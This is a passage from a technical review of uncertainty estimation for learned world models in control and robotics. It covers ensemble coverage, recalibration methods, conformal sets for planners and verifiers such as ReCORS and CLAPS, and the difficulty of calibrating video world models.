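Ensembles and dropout are overconfident in some studies but not all. For a target of 90%, *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) reports coverage of 18% to 43% for dropout, depending on the dropout rate, and 52% to 72% for ensembles of two to seven members. *Physics-Informed Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports 82% to nearly 100% for dropout and ensembles of three. Part of the shortfall for small ensembles comes from having so few members. Even if the truth and five members were independent draws from one normal distribution, an interval of 1.645 sample standard deviations around the members' mean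 would cover only 79%. The rest depends on the problem and the training, so an engineer cannot assume that a method that was conservative on one system will be conservative on another.

### When ranking is enough

An ensemble with poor coverage can still be useful. In offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded data without trying new actions, algorithms such as MOPO subtract a penalty from the predicted reward when the world model is uncertain, so the planner avoids actions with uncertain outcomes. The penalty mainly has to be higher where the model's error is larger. If every uncertainty estimate is ten times too small, the engineer can make the penalty's weight ten times larger and get the same plan as with correctly scaled estimates.

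Disagreement between ensemble members is fairly good at ranking predictions by their error. In Singh's test, the rank correlation between disagreement and error over 100 steps was 0.90, in the same model whose coverage was 4.6%. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two quantities always put the predictions in the same order. Part of the correlation could come from both quantities growing with the horizon, but disagreement ranked the errors better than the step number did.

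Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six measures of uncertainty on two simulated robots, half-cheetah and the one-legged hopper. They first trained ensembles on data from one controller and tested them on data from others. To impose the kind of shift that a planner causes, they then trained controllers inside the world model without any penalty and picked the five whose reward the model overestimated most. At each step of the resulting rollouts, they loaded the model's state and action into the simulator and compared the simulator's next state with the model's. This measures one-step errors along a rollout, not the total distance between the predicted and true trajectories.

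The standard deviation of the whole ensemble, which includes both disagreement and predicted noise, was among the best measures. Its rank correlation with the error on data from other controllers was 0.82 for half-cheetah and 0.79 for hopper. For the controllers that exploited the model, it fell to 0.61 for half-cheetah but stayed at 0.79 for hopper. Linear correlations were lower, between 0.52 and 0.64, which again suggests that the order of the uncertainties is more reliable than their size. Two other, more complicated measures had almost no correlation with the error on half-cheetah.

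Lu and colleagues also found that one-step errors came in spikes rather than growing steadily along a rollout, and that the model could return to accurate predictions after a spike. A random step from the largest 1% of errors has a higher ensemble standard deviation than a random other step 93% of the time. But because such large errors are rare, about three in four alarms based on the standard deviation would be false. This may be acceptable for a penalty, since a mistaken penalty only loses some reward.

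The ranking was good enough to improve control. With the ensemble's standard deviation as the penalty and rollouts of 20 steps, the average score on a standard set of robot tasks was 43% higher than MOPO's, even though MOPO's settings were tuned for each task. When Lu and colleagues also tuned their settings for each data set, the best weight for this penalty ranged from about 1 to 37. Part of that range reflects differences between the tasks, but it also means that nobody could have determined the right amount of caution from the ensemble alone.

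A single weight cannot correct every error of scale, either. In Singh's model, the factor needed grew from 6.6 at one step to 42 over 368 steps, so any constant weight would be too small for long rollouts or too large for short ones. A planner that searches widely will also tend to find actions for which all the members are wrong in the same direction. The members disagree little about these actions, so the penalty is small, as is any uncertainty set that a verifier might build from their disagreement.

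## Experiments on correcting stated uncertainty after training

If an ensemble's uncertainty estimates rank its errors well but are too large or too small, recalibration may be able to correct their size without retraining. It compares the predicted probabilities with observed frequencies on held-out data, then adjusts the probabilities to match. It uses only the model's outputs, so it works with any kind of network.

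### Relabelling the quantiles

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, give the usual method for forecasts of a number. Let F(y) be the stated probability of an outcome of at most y. The engineer then does the following:

1. For each held-out case, calculate u = F(y) at the outcome that occurred.
2. For each level p, find the fraction of held-out cases with u ≤ p.
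3. Fit a non-decreasing function R that maps each stated level p to this observed fraction.
4. For a new forecast, replace F(y) with R(F(y)).

Suppose a model predicts the cart's average advance correctly but gives the slip a standard deviation of 0.63 cm, when the true value is 1 cm. Its 90% intervals extend ±1.04 cm and contain only 70% of outcomes, with 15% on either side. R therefore maps the stated level 5% to 15%, and 95% to 85%. To get an interval that really contains 90% of outcomes, the engineer uses the stated levels that R maps to 5% and 95%, which are about 0.45% and 99.55%. The corrected 90% interval is ±1.645 cm, which was the model's 99.1% interval before correction.

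Kuleshov and colleagues tested recalibration on eight standard data sets. They measured calibration error as the sum of squared gaps between stated and observed frequencies. For a dropout network, recalibration reduced the error on all eight, from 0.125 to 0.030 on average. Deep ensembles of five networks averaged 0.126 without recalibration. For Bayesian linear regression, recalibration raised the error slightly on two of the eight.

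In these experiments, Kuleshov and colleagues fitted R on the same data as the network. They saw no significant overfitting but advise using separate data. If a network had memorised its training data, R would be far too optimistic.

### Scaling the standard deviation

A simpler correction multiplies every stated standard deviation by one factor s. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, choose the s that gives held-out data the highest likelihood. For normal forecasts with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is

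s² = average of (y − μ)²/σ².

In the example above, s is about 1.59. Because s is a single number, estimating it takes little data. With 100 independent normal errors, its standard error is about 7% of its value. In tests on locating objects in images, Levi and colleagues found that scaling worked about as well as relabelling the quantiles. If a model predicts several quantities, each can have its own factor, as in *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (2023).

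However, scaling can't change the shape of the distribution. Suppose 10% of the cart's steps are on oil, where slip has a standard deviation of 3 cm, and the model predicts 1 cm everywhere. With plenty of data, s is 1.34. The corrected 68% interval then contains 77% of outcomes, and the corrected 99.9% interval contains 98.6%. The second error matters more for verification, because outcomes fall outside that interval 14 times as often as stated.

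Split conformal prediction amounts to recalibration at one chosen coverage level. If the score is the error divided by σ, multiplying σ by the conformal threshold gives correct coverage at that level, whatever the shape of the error distribution. For 99.9% coverage of the cart's steps, the conformal method gives an interval of ±7.7 cm, compared with ±4.4 cm from scaling, but it needs at least 999 held-out steps.

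*Modular Conformal Calibration* (Marx, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) treats quantile relabelling and conformal intervals as members of one family and proves a finite-sample guarantee for that family. If the n held-out cases are independent, the scores are continuous and R interpolates linearly between the scores, each stated probability is within 1/(n + 1) of the true frequency, which is one percentage point when n is 99. Like the basic conformal guarantee, this one holds on average over calibration sets, so the error with a single set can be larger.

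None of these methods adds information about which predictions are risky. Levi and colleagues give an extreme example in which the outcome is always standard normal and the forecast is a Cauchy distribution whose width is random and unrelated to the outcome. Outcomes still fall below each stated quantile exactly as often as they should. They propose a stricter test that groups forecasts by their stated σ and compares σ with the root-mean-square error in each group. Another remedy is to make the correction depend on the situation. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) does this for a robot's dynamics, using images of the surroundings, and gives a probabilistic guarantee on safety over one step.

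### Recalibration inside a planner

*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) applied quantile relabelling to world models. In each round, its algorithm runs the agent, adds the new transitions to all earlier ones, and splits the combined data into training and calibration sets. It then trains the model, fits R, and plans the next round with the corrected model.

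Their first test had no rollouts. In a contextual bandit problem, an agent sees some information, picks one of several options and receives a reward. The algorithm LinUCB picks the option with the highest upper confidence limit, assuming that rewards depend linearly on the information. The second test was stock control for the 100 best-selling items of an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. A dropout network predicted sales for the next five days, and the planner tried to minimise the sum of wasted and missing items. The totals were:

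| Test | Reward without correction | Reward with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, synthetic linear data | 1,210 | 1,210 |
| Bandit, synthetic beta data | 1,176 | 1,175 |
| Bandit, Mushroom data | 1,429 | 1,676 |
| Bandit, Covertype data | 558 | 678 |
| Bandit, Adult data | 131 | 199 |
| Bandit, Census data | 208 | 604 |
| Stock control | −20,506 | −16,793 |

Recalibration made no difference on the synthetic data, where LinUCB's assumptions held. It helped on the four real data sets, although the corrected agent still earned only 17% to 56% of the best possible reward. In stock control, the corrected planner wasted more than twice as many items (7,466 instead of 3,148) but ran short of far fewer (9,327 instead of 17,358). One would expect this if the original model had understated the chance of high demand. Based on these totals, losses fell by 18%, although the paper's text gives the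 figure as 14%.

The third test used the ensembles of Chua and colleagues on three simulated control tasks. Malik and colleagues fitted a logistic curve for each state variable after every trial and applied these curves at every step of the rollouts. On half-cheetah, the corrected version came close to the best achievable reward after about 180,000 time steps, which they describe as half the data the previous leading method needed. On the other two tasks, it did at least as well as the uncorrected version.

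There is less evidence about calibration itself. Malik and colleagues plot calibration but do not report a numerical score for it before and after correction, and their plots for the control tasks show one-step predictions on cart-pole. The corrected predictions were better calibrated in early trials, but they were also more accurate and had narrower intervals. Correction can shift the centre of a forecast as well as change its width, so some of the extra reward may have come from better central predictions.

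They also prove that a calibrated model of a finite-state system gives the correct value for a policy. The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because both the calibration and the value are averages over the states that this policy visits in the long run. A model that always predicted the long-run distribution of states, whatever the current state and action, would satisfy the theorem but would be useless for choosing between actions.

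Later authors have mostly accepted the result. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) cites calibrated model-based reinforcement learning as evidence that better calibration can improve planning and exploration. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) assumes a calibrated model and notes that engineers can recalibrate a network's one-step predictions. This correction holds only on average, as does the similar one mentioned by Curi and colleagues.

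A newer experiment gives less reason to expect better calibration to raise rewards. In *HopCast*, Shahid and Fleming (2025) replaced the ensemble in Chua and colleagues' planner with a single network and a second one that corrects its rollouts. Rewards on four control tasks were almost the same as the ensemble's (7,170 against 7,100 on half-cheetah and 181 against 183 on cart-pole, for example). The new method was better calibrated on average than an ensemble, but Shahid and Fleming measured this on five other simulated systems and took the ensemble's rewards from Chua and colleagues' paper, so the comparison is loose. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that an uncalibrated model may plan well if it ranks the actions correctly.

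### Why rollouts can stay miscalibrated

A correction fitted to single steps can be perfect for single steps and still fail for rollouts. One reason is that errors may be correlated over time. For example, a damp patch may affect several steps in a row. Suppose the cart's slip has a standard deviation of 1 cm at every step, and the model predicts this correctly. The correlation between neighbouring slips is 0.6, and it shrinks by the same factor with each further step. If the model draws each slip independently, its rollouts have a standard deviation of 7.1 cm at step 50, but the true value is 13.9 cm. The stated 95% interval for step 50 then contains the truth only 68% of the time.

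With a correlation of −0.6, the true standard deviation would be only 3.6 cm, and the interval would be far too wide. One-step calibration is the same in both cases, so the engineer can't use it to predict whether the rollout's interval will be too narrow or too wide.

The other reason is that the model's inputs change. The engineer fits R on states that the real system visited, but from the second step of a rollout onwards, the model's input is a state it predicted. After 30 steps, a simulated robot may have a combination of joint angles and speeds that no real robot ever had. The held-out data contain no outcomes for such states, so there is no evidence that the correction works there.

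In measured rollouts, stated uncertainty can be too small or too large. Correcting the published robot ensemble in Singh's test for one step would still leave its stated errors nearly five times too small over 100 steps. In *Full Shot Predictions for the DIII-D Tokamak via Deep Recurrent Networks*, Char, Chung and colleagues (2024) trained four networks on past fusion reactor experiments, predicted the plasma in steps of 25 milliseconds, and tested on the most recent 5% of 7,884 experiments. When they sampled from the predicted distributions, the short-term predictions were very well calibrated, but the intervals were increasingly too wide at longer horizons. When they used only the networks' means, the intervals were far too narrow.

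The way a program carries uncertainty forward can therefore matter more than a correction to each step. Shahid and Fleming compared three ways of doing this with the same kind of ensemble, at three noise levels for each of five systems. Their calibration error sums the squared gaps between stated and observed frequencies at nine confidence levels. Sampling trajectories gave an average error of 0.075, or a typical gap of about 9 percentage points. Passing on only the mean gave 0.21 (15 points), and replacing the sampled states with a single normal distribution at every step gave 0.68 (27 points).

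### A separate correction for each horizon

The direct solution is to compare whole rollouts with whole held-out runs and fit a correction factor for each step. In the cart example with positively correlated slips, the factor would be 1 at step 1 and 1.96 at step 50. These factors account for both correlated errors and invented states, because both were present in the rollouts used to fit them.

Estimating a correction factor for one late step takes much more data than estimating a one-step factor. Singh's 20 trajectories contain 8,000 steps, so a one-step factor would have a standard error of about 0.8% if the steps were independent. A factor for one late step is estimated from only 20 errors, one per trajectory, so its standard error is about 16%, even if the errors are normal.

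Singh fitted a scaling factor for each horizon on nine of the robot's ten recordings and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for every recording. For the published ensemble, coverage within one standard deviation came within ten percentage points of the 68% target at every horizon. Coverage within two standard deviations was 84% over 100 steps, against a target of 95%. The errors had heavier tails than a normal distribution, which scaling cannot correct, and a verifier depends on those tails.

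Shahid and Fleming's corrector avoids separate fits by taking the number of steps as an input, together with the starting state and the current prediction. It looks up the errors of similar cases. Its average calibration error was 0.046, a typical gap of about 7 points, but ensembles with sampled trajectories were better calibrated on one of the five systems at all three noise levels. The paper describes shuffling the steps of all trajectories together before splitting them into training and test data. If the reported scores come from that split, the corrector had already seen errors from neighbouring steps of the same runs, which would inflate its scores.

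Correcting each horizon separately also leaves the engineer without a single consistent model, and more data cannot fix this. Drawing separately from the corrected distributions for steps 49 and 50 could move the cart backwards by 20 cm in one step. The uncertainty at a given position also depends on how many steps ago the prediction began, so the cart at 300 cm has one distribution for its next position if the rollout started there and another if it started at zero. Robust value iteration and most planners need one set of transition probabilities that applies at every step. Per-horizon corrections are therefore better suited to a verifier that checks predictive sets for a fixed controller than to a planner that searches over actions. The verifier would still need a way to combine the separate steps into coverage of the whole trajectory.

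### How long a correction lasts

Recalibration is meant to make a model's stated frequencies match those of the held-out distribution. Theorems bound the error at a finite sample size for quantile relabelling and conformal prediction, but a single scaling factor may leave a mismatch even with unlimited data. Any guarantee applies only to the particular model that was calibrated. *Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities* (2026) lists the choices an engineer must fix before calibration, including the predictor and its pre-processing. Retraining the network therefore invalidates R, even if the system and the controller stay the same.

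The guarantee no longer applies after a distribution shift unless the engineer refits R on data from the new conditions. Kuleshov and colleagues warn that recalibration can make a forecast worse after such a shift. If the model predicts the same slip on dry track and on oil, recalibration does not remove that error, and R only offsets it for one mixture of surfaces.

A policy update can cause this kind of shift. Malik and colleagues refitted their correction after every trial, using data from all the policies run so far. After ten trials of equal length, only a tenth of the data comes from the latest policy and none from the next one, which the planner chooses using the corrected model. Because they refitted so often, their results don't show how quickly an old correction would have failed.

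Singh's data give some idea of how well a correction carries over without any deliberate shift. On recordings that the ensemble had never seen, with the same robot and gait, the per-horizon factors met their target in only 72 of 180 separate checks. Pooled over all the recordings, coverage over 100 steps was 67%, very close to the 68% target. Each check used a single held-out unit, so some of the failures must be chance. But a verifier also deals with one run at a time, and the pooled figure would be little help if the factor were too small for the robot's next run.

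To measure the decay directly, an engineer would have to freeze the correction, update the policy several times, and compute coverage after each update. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends a related test that compares the model's uncertainty in unfamiliar but harmless states with its uncertainty just before the system violates a safety constraint.

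## Experiments that give conformal sets to a planner or verifier

A few research groups have built conformal sets for planners and verifiers, mostly in simulation and on systems whose state the controller measures directly.

### A policy trained for verification

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* presents ReCORS, a method that trains a neural world model and a control policy together so that a verifier can later prove the policy safe. It has five stages:

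1. Train the world model on random actions, then keep updating it on runs of the latest policy. The loss gives more weight to errors in state variables that matter for safety.
2. Train a second network to estimate the conformal radius for each state and action. This estimate is differentiable, so the policy can learn to keep its predicted states at least that far from the unsafe region. Training starts with a short horizon and gradually lengthens it.
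3. Compute proper conformal radii for every step of the rollout from 1,000 calibration trajectories.
4. Roll out the model from 2,000 new starting states, and count the rollouts in which every set avoids the unsafe region.
5. Turn this count into a lower bound on the probability that a whole run is safe.

The radius for step 30 comes from comparing the true state after 30 steps with the model's 30-step prediction, so computing it doesn't require a Lipschitz constant. The calibration runs have to come from the final policy, and the guarantee applies only to that policy.

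The paper tests ReCORS in seven simulated settings: cart-pole, lane following, a drone in two dimensions and in three, a two-dimensional drone with moving obstacles, a car that drives to a goal among obstacles, and half-cheetah with a speed limit. The permitted error α was 10% for the whole trajectory. On cart-pole, ReCORS certified safety with high probability for 50 steps (2.5 seconds) and beyond, while five earlier algorithms for safe reinforcement learning gave no useful guarantee beyond about 20 steps. Two of them did as well as ReCORS on the drones, but only because their policies learned to keep the drones almost still. In runs much longer than the verified horizon, the ReCORS policies broke the safety constraints on very few time steps. Some of the less safe policies earned more reward.

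The paper computed the radii both with the union bound and with the weighted trajectory score of Cleaveland and colleagues. The two certificates mostly coincided, and for the two-dimensional drone the union bound did better. The paper attributes this to the bounds being similar at all steps, which made the best weights nearly equal, and says that equal weights correspond to the union bound. But with equal weights, the radius is the 90% quantile of the largest error in each run, whereas the union bound over 50 steps uses the 99.8% quantile of the error at each step. A more likely reason is that the certificate depends only on the number of passes, so the difference in size has no effect if both kinds of set avoid the unsafe region from nearly every starting state.

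### The 83% ceiling

If V of the N starting states pass the check, the theorem in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* gives

P(safe) ≥ (V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) (1 − α)(1 − δ).

With N = 2,000, α = 10% and δ = 5%, the bound when every starting state passes is

(1 − 0.030) × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83.

No policy can get a certificate above 83% with these settings, however safe it is. The first factor allows for sampling error in the starting states, and the second allows for runs that leave their sets. The third is meant to allow for an unrepresentative sample of starting states.

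The paper gives only a short proof sketch, and the argument has two problems. The smaller one is the factor 1 − δ, which is 0.95 here. With a very unlucky sample, all 2,000 starting states could pass even if half of all possible ones would fail, and the theorem would still give 83%. Multiplying by 0.95 cannot rule this out. The correct statement is that the inequality, without the factor, holds with 95% confidence over the sample.

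The larger problem is that the argument holds only if the sets contain the true trajectory with probability 90% from every fixed starting state. Split conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states, and for continuous states no useful method can guarantee more without further assumptions. The difference matters in these experiments because the paper's equations for cart-pole, lane following and the drones contain no randomness. Once the radii are fixed, the sets either always or never contain the true trajectory from a given starting state.

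Suppose that half of the starting states pass the check, including all of the 10% with misses. The argument then establishes safety for only 40% of runs, and the other 60% could all be unsafe. But even with unlimited verification data, the theorem would give 0.5 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 43%, so it is false if coverage is only marginal.

The repair is simple. A run can be unsafe only if its starting state fails the check or its true trajectory leaves the sets, so

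P(safe) ≥ P(pass) − P(miss).

This needs only the average miss rate, but for a single calibration set that rate can be above 10%. The trajectory score used 100 of the calibration runs to choose its weights and 900 to compute the threshold. By the beta distribution for 900 runs, the miss rate is at most 12.0% with 97.5% confidence. The sampling allowance of 3.0 percentage points also holds with 97.5% confidence, so the combined bound holds with 95% confidence:

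| Starting states that pass | Theorem as printed | Repaired bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | 85% |
| 90% | 74% | 75% |
| 70% | 57% | 55% |
| 50% | 40% | 35% |

The corrected bound is slightly higher than the published one if more than about 86% of starting states pass, and lower otherwise. So although the published proof is wrong, the published certificates near the maximum are about right.

The ceiling is due mostly to the choice of α. With α = 1% and the same 900 runs, the repaired bound could reach about 95% if every starting state still passed with the larger sets. At that α, 900 runs would be too few for the union bound over 50 steps, which would need 4,999.

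However, for a fixed policy under fixed conditions, counting safe runs could give a much stronger guarantee than the certificate does from the same data. If all 1,000 calibration runs stayed safe, the policy is safe in at least 99.7% of runs with 95% confidence, and this calculation uses no world model. The sets are still useful in other ways, since a controller could refuse to start from a state that fails the check, and the policy can learn caution from the estimated radii.

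The paper doesn't report how large its final sets are or how often they contained new closed-loop runs, in which the policy reacts to the true state at every step. It also doesn't test any deliberate distribution shift.

### Planning outside the training data

In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) let a planner enter regions where its world model has no training data. The planner plans 15 steps ahead and replans after every action. It uses system level synthesis, which chooses a trajectory together with a feedback rule for correcting deviations from it. As in Koller and colleagues' method, this feedback slows the growth of the sets.

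An ellipsoid bounds the model's one-step error at each planned state and action. A network predicts its shape, and weighted conformal prediction determines its size. A calibration point at distance d from the planned state and action has weight ρ^d, with ρ = 0.97 for a simulated car. Far from the data, the ellipsoid can grow because the calibration points lose weight relative to the planned point, whose error the method treats as infinite. It can also grow because the planner adds every error it observes to the calibration data.

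To get a guarantee, Srinivasan and colleagues assume that errors change gradually. The total variation distance between the score distributions at two points must be at most a constant ε times the distance between the points. Coverage at each step then falls by at most 2ε times the weighted average distance to the calibration points, plus an allowance for the width of the reachable set. With ε = 0.001 and an average distance of 5, the distance term lowers coverage by up to one percentage point per step, or 15 points over 15 steps, on top of the permitted 10% error. The engineer would have to know ε in advance, as with a kernel model's norm.

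The assumption also conflicts with the paper's assumption that the true dynamics are deterministic. With deterministic dynamics, the error at a given state and action is a single number. If the errors at two states differ at all, their distributions are at total variation distance 1, however close the states are. The error distribution can therefore change gradually in total variation only if the errors are random.

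Replanning weakens the guarantee further. Every plan adds at least 0.1/15, or 0.67%, to the permitted error, so the bound reaches zero after 150 plans even without any shift. The proof also requires the planned states to be independent of the calibration data, but the planner uses those data to choose its plans.

Only the shape of the network's predicted uncertainty ellipsoid affects the result. Its overall size cancels out because the method divides all the calibration errors by the uncertainty predicted at the new point, then multiplies the resulting threshold by the same uncertainty. Suppose the network correctly predicts that slip has a standard deviation of 3 cm on oil, and all the calibration errors come from dry track, where it is 1 cm. With equal weights, the 95% interval on oil is still about ±1.96 cm. If the method divided each calibration error by the uncertainty predicted at its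 own state, the interval would be ±5.88 cm. The extra width therefore has to come from the weights and the new observations.

This fits what happened when the car drove in a region without training data, where an added force steered it towards an obstacle. The one-step errors began outside the ellipsoids and gradually moved inside as new observations arrived. Srinivasan and colleagues give no coverage rate for this test. They varied the number of calibration points from 2,250 to 4,250, and the planner adapted faster with fewer points. The old points from elsewhere probably dilute the new ones. The weights fall slowly with distance, so a point 10 units away still has 74% of the full weight. If all weights were equal, raising the threshold would take about 15 unusually large new errors with 2,250 old points and about 28 with 4,250.

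Inside the training region, the ellipsoids contained more than 99.33% of the one-step errors, which was the target for each step. This coverage was measured in closed loop, while the planner was using the sets to drive, but only for single steps, not whole trajectories.

The other tests counted failures. In one, the car had to cross a gap in the training data where both its steering and its acceleration were different. In another, a quadcopter with 12 state variables flew around a sphere whose surroundings pulled it downwards in a way the model had never seen. Each planner made 10 runs per test:

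| Failures in 10 runs | No error sets | Fixed ball | Ellipsoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car inside the training region | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car crossing a gap in the data | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Quadcopter near the obstacle | 6 | no result | 2 |

One of the two quadcopter failures with ellipsoids was a numerical problem that did not cause a collision. The samples are also small, and ten runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. If the two quadcopter planners were equally reliable, a difference at least this large would occur about 17% of the time.

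The paper plots the sizes of the sets but reports their effect mainly as distance from the obstacle, which has a radius of 1 m. As the car crossed the gap, its closest approach averaged 1.46 m with ellipsoids, 1.38 m with the ball and 1.32 m without error sets. The implementation omits the allowance for linearizing the dynamics, which Srinivasan and colleagues say is small in practice, so the proof does not fully cover these runs.

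Avoiding unfamiliar states worked better than trying to bound the errors there. A further test penalized the planner for moving away from the calibration data. The car took a longer route, mostly through familiar states, and the average prediction error fell from 0.028 to 0.0034.

### Intervals on reward

An earlier method, PlanCP, combines conformal prediction with a diffusion model, which generates a whole plan by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Sun, Jiang and colleagues presented it in *Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty-Aware Planning with Diffusion Dynamics Model* (2023). During training, they add a penalty equal to a high quantile of the differences between generated and expert trajectories. After training, they run the plans in a simulator and compute an interval for the reward.

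This interval contains rewards, not states, so a verifier cannot use it to check whether a robot hits a wall. Its coverage is also below the 90% target. Sun and colleagues set α to 10%, but their formula gives an interval from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the calibration rewards. With plenty of data, such an interval contains 80% of new rewards. To contain 90%, it would have to run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

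The tests covered three mazes and six combinations of a simulated robot and a data set. PlanCP had narrower intervals than the original diffusion planner in six of the nine tests and wider ones in three. In the largest maze, its interval width was 70.7, compared with 71.1 for the original planner, for an average reward of about 131. The differences in width are mostly small, and they reflect how much rewards vary between runs, not the model's error in predicting the next state.

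In the simplest maze, PlanCP's average reward was 116.4, but its interval ran from 121.1 to 142.9. If both figures describe the same runs, the worst tenth must have averaged about 52 or less for the mean to fall below the interval. The interval leaves out those runs, which a safety engineer would care about most. Sun and colleagues describe a check of the interval on test data but report no coverage rate. They did not test PlanCP under a deliberate distribution shift or on a real robot.

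### Curved sets for wheeled robots

The shape of a conformal set can matter as much as its threshold. If a wheeled robot turns slightly more or less than commanded while driving forward, its possible end points lie along an arc. An ellipsoid that covers this arc also contains places the robot could not reach, which can make a planner too cautious.

Marques, Ghaffari and Berenson (2025), in *Lies We Can Trust*, use the geometry of position and heading to avoid this. Their method, CLAPS, describes each error as the steady motion (forwards, sideways and turning) that would carry the robot from its predicted pose to its true one. It measures the size of this motion relative to the uncertainty predicted for the same transition. Split conformal prediction gives an ellipsoid of such motions, and converting the motions back into poses produces a banana-shaped set. Because the conversion is one-to-one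 for turns of less than half a circle, this set has the same coverage as the ellipsoid.

The set covers the robot's pose after one half-second action from an exactly known starting state. A longer plan would need a way to propagate the set through each action, since every later action starts from an uncertain pose.

Marques and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-wheeled robot with random disturbances to its commands. They calibrated on 40,500 transitions and simulated 100,000 outcomes for each of 625 test cases. All the conformal methods reached the target of 90% average coverage, but two standard filters without calibration did not. CLAPS produced the smallest sets by volume of any calibrated method in all 625 cases. The simplest conformal sets, balls around a point prediction, were too large to plot on the same scale.

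The calibration and test data had only approximately the same distribution, although the paper treats the two distributions as identical. The calibration data used three values for each starting speed and commanded acceleration, and the tests used five over the same ranges. As a result, 544 of the 625 test cases were combinations of values absent from the calibration data. Coverage therefore held under a mild shift, but only for conditions within the calibration ranges.

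Marques and colleagues also ran CLAPS on a real wheeled robot, the MBot, and report that its sets were smaller in volume and represented the uncertainty better than those from existing methods. Their experiments test the sets for given actions, and no planner uses the sets to choose actions. Their software can rebuild a set up to 25 times a second, which would be fast enough to check for collisions before each half-second action.

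## Experiments with models that generate video

The planners and verifiers in those experiments used models that predict a few measured variables, such as position and speed. A video world model predicts camera images instead. It takes one or more frames, usually with a planned sequence of actions, and generates the frames that should follow. Most current video models are diffusion models, so they produce a different video from each draw of random noise. Engineers can train them on recordings without deciding which variables describe the state. However, a predictive set for such a model would have to contain images.

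### Why sets of images are hard to use

A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. An engineer could put an interval around each one, but 95% coverage of the whole image by the union bound would require about 3.9 million calibration images. Calibrating a single score, such as the largest error in the image, requires only 19 images, but one badly predicted pixel can widen the intervals for all the others.

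Separate intervals for each pixel also work badly when several futures are possible. Suppose the track forks and the cart may go left or right. Each pixel on either branch needs an interval that allows for both a cart and empty track. The set then contains both possible futures, but also images with two carts or none.

A limit on the total pixel error can also fail to distinguish a moved object from a change in lighting. Suppose a black cart fills 10 × 10 pixels of a white image. Moving it to a position that doesn't overlap the old one changes 200 pixels, which gives a mean squared error of 0.003 if pixel values range from 0 to 1. Changing the brightness of the whole image by 5.5% of the full range gives the same error. A set large enough to allow for such a change when a cloud passes would therefore include images of the cart hitting the wall. Real models can have larger errors. *World Models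 That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports an average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, a logarithmic measure of pixel error) of 18.6 decibels for a model of robot videos. This is a mean squared error of about 0.014, more than four times the error from moving the cart.

Pixel error is also a poor guide to whether a planner will choose well. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) had a planner generate a video for each candidate action and pick the action with the best predicted result. They measured regret, the loss compared with the best available action, on a scale where a random action scores 1 on average. In a simulated task of pushing blocks across a table, PSNR had almost no rank correlation with regret across decisions made with the same model (about −0.03). A standard model produced more realistic videos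 than the model their method selected, but had 3.1 times the regret.

Kim and colleagues propose a certificate that combines the model's error on validation data with a measure of how well the training data cover the planner's actions. In the same task, it approved 22% of decisions, which had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. The certificate gives an upper bound on how much better another action could have been. This isn't enough to verify that no collision will occur, because even the best available action may be unsafe.

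A generative model can supply a better score than pixel distance. *TRACE* (2026) scores outcomes with diffusion and flow-matching models, and keeps the usual marginal guarantee. But a verifier also has to search the resulting set for its most dangerous member. *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation* (2026) measures a set's complexity by its number of convex pieces, and notes that finding the worst case takes much more computation for complex sets.

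Because of these difficulties, researchers have also tried to quantify uncertainty about something simpler than a complete image, such as a small region of a frame, a video as a whole, or a physical quantity measured in the video.

### Confidence in each part of a frame

C3, the method of Mei and colleagues, estimates confidence for small parts of each frame. Their video model compresses frames into much smaller arrays of numbers, called latents, and generates new frames in that form. A second network, the probe, takes the video model's internal features and the robot's actions as input. For each number in the latent video, it estimates the probability that the generated value is within a threshold ε of the true one. The probe's training loss is a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the estimated probability and the result (1 if the value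 was within ε, 0 if not).

One version of the probe has a single fixed error threshold. A second divides the possible errors into bins and gives a probability for each. A third takes the threshold, ε, as an input, so an engineer can choose it after training. A colour map turns the probabilities into a heatmap over the video, with red marking the uncertain regions.

If C3's probe gives a probability of 95%, the interval of ±ε around the generated value should contain the true value 95% of the time. Mei and colleagues test this by comparing stated probabilities with observed frequencies. On Bridge, a collection of real robot-arm recordings, they used 110 test trajectories and show the calibration errors of the three versions in a bar chart. In the text, they report an expected calibration error of about 10 percentage points and a largest error in any bin of about 17. These figures appear in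 a passage on unfamiliar conditions that refers back to earlier results, so it is unclear which test they describe. On DROID, a more varied collection, the errors were about 7 and 17 points over 83 trajectories. At strict thresholds the probe tended to be underconfident, which is safer than being overconfident.

That accuracy is probably good enough for a heatmap but not for a set that must contain a whole frame. The latent form of a 256 × 256 frame has 4,096 numbers, so guaranteeing 95% coverage of the frame by the union bound requires 99.9988% coverage of each number. A calibration test with 20 bins, each five percentage points wide, cannot distinguish 99.9988% from 99%. A low average calibration error can also hide poor calibration where it matters most. Suppose confidence is perfectly calibrated on the background, which fills 95% of a frame, but the robot's gripper fills the other 5%,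 and there the stated confidence is 90% while the true coverage is 50%. The expected calibration error is then only 2 percentage points.

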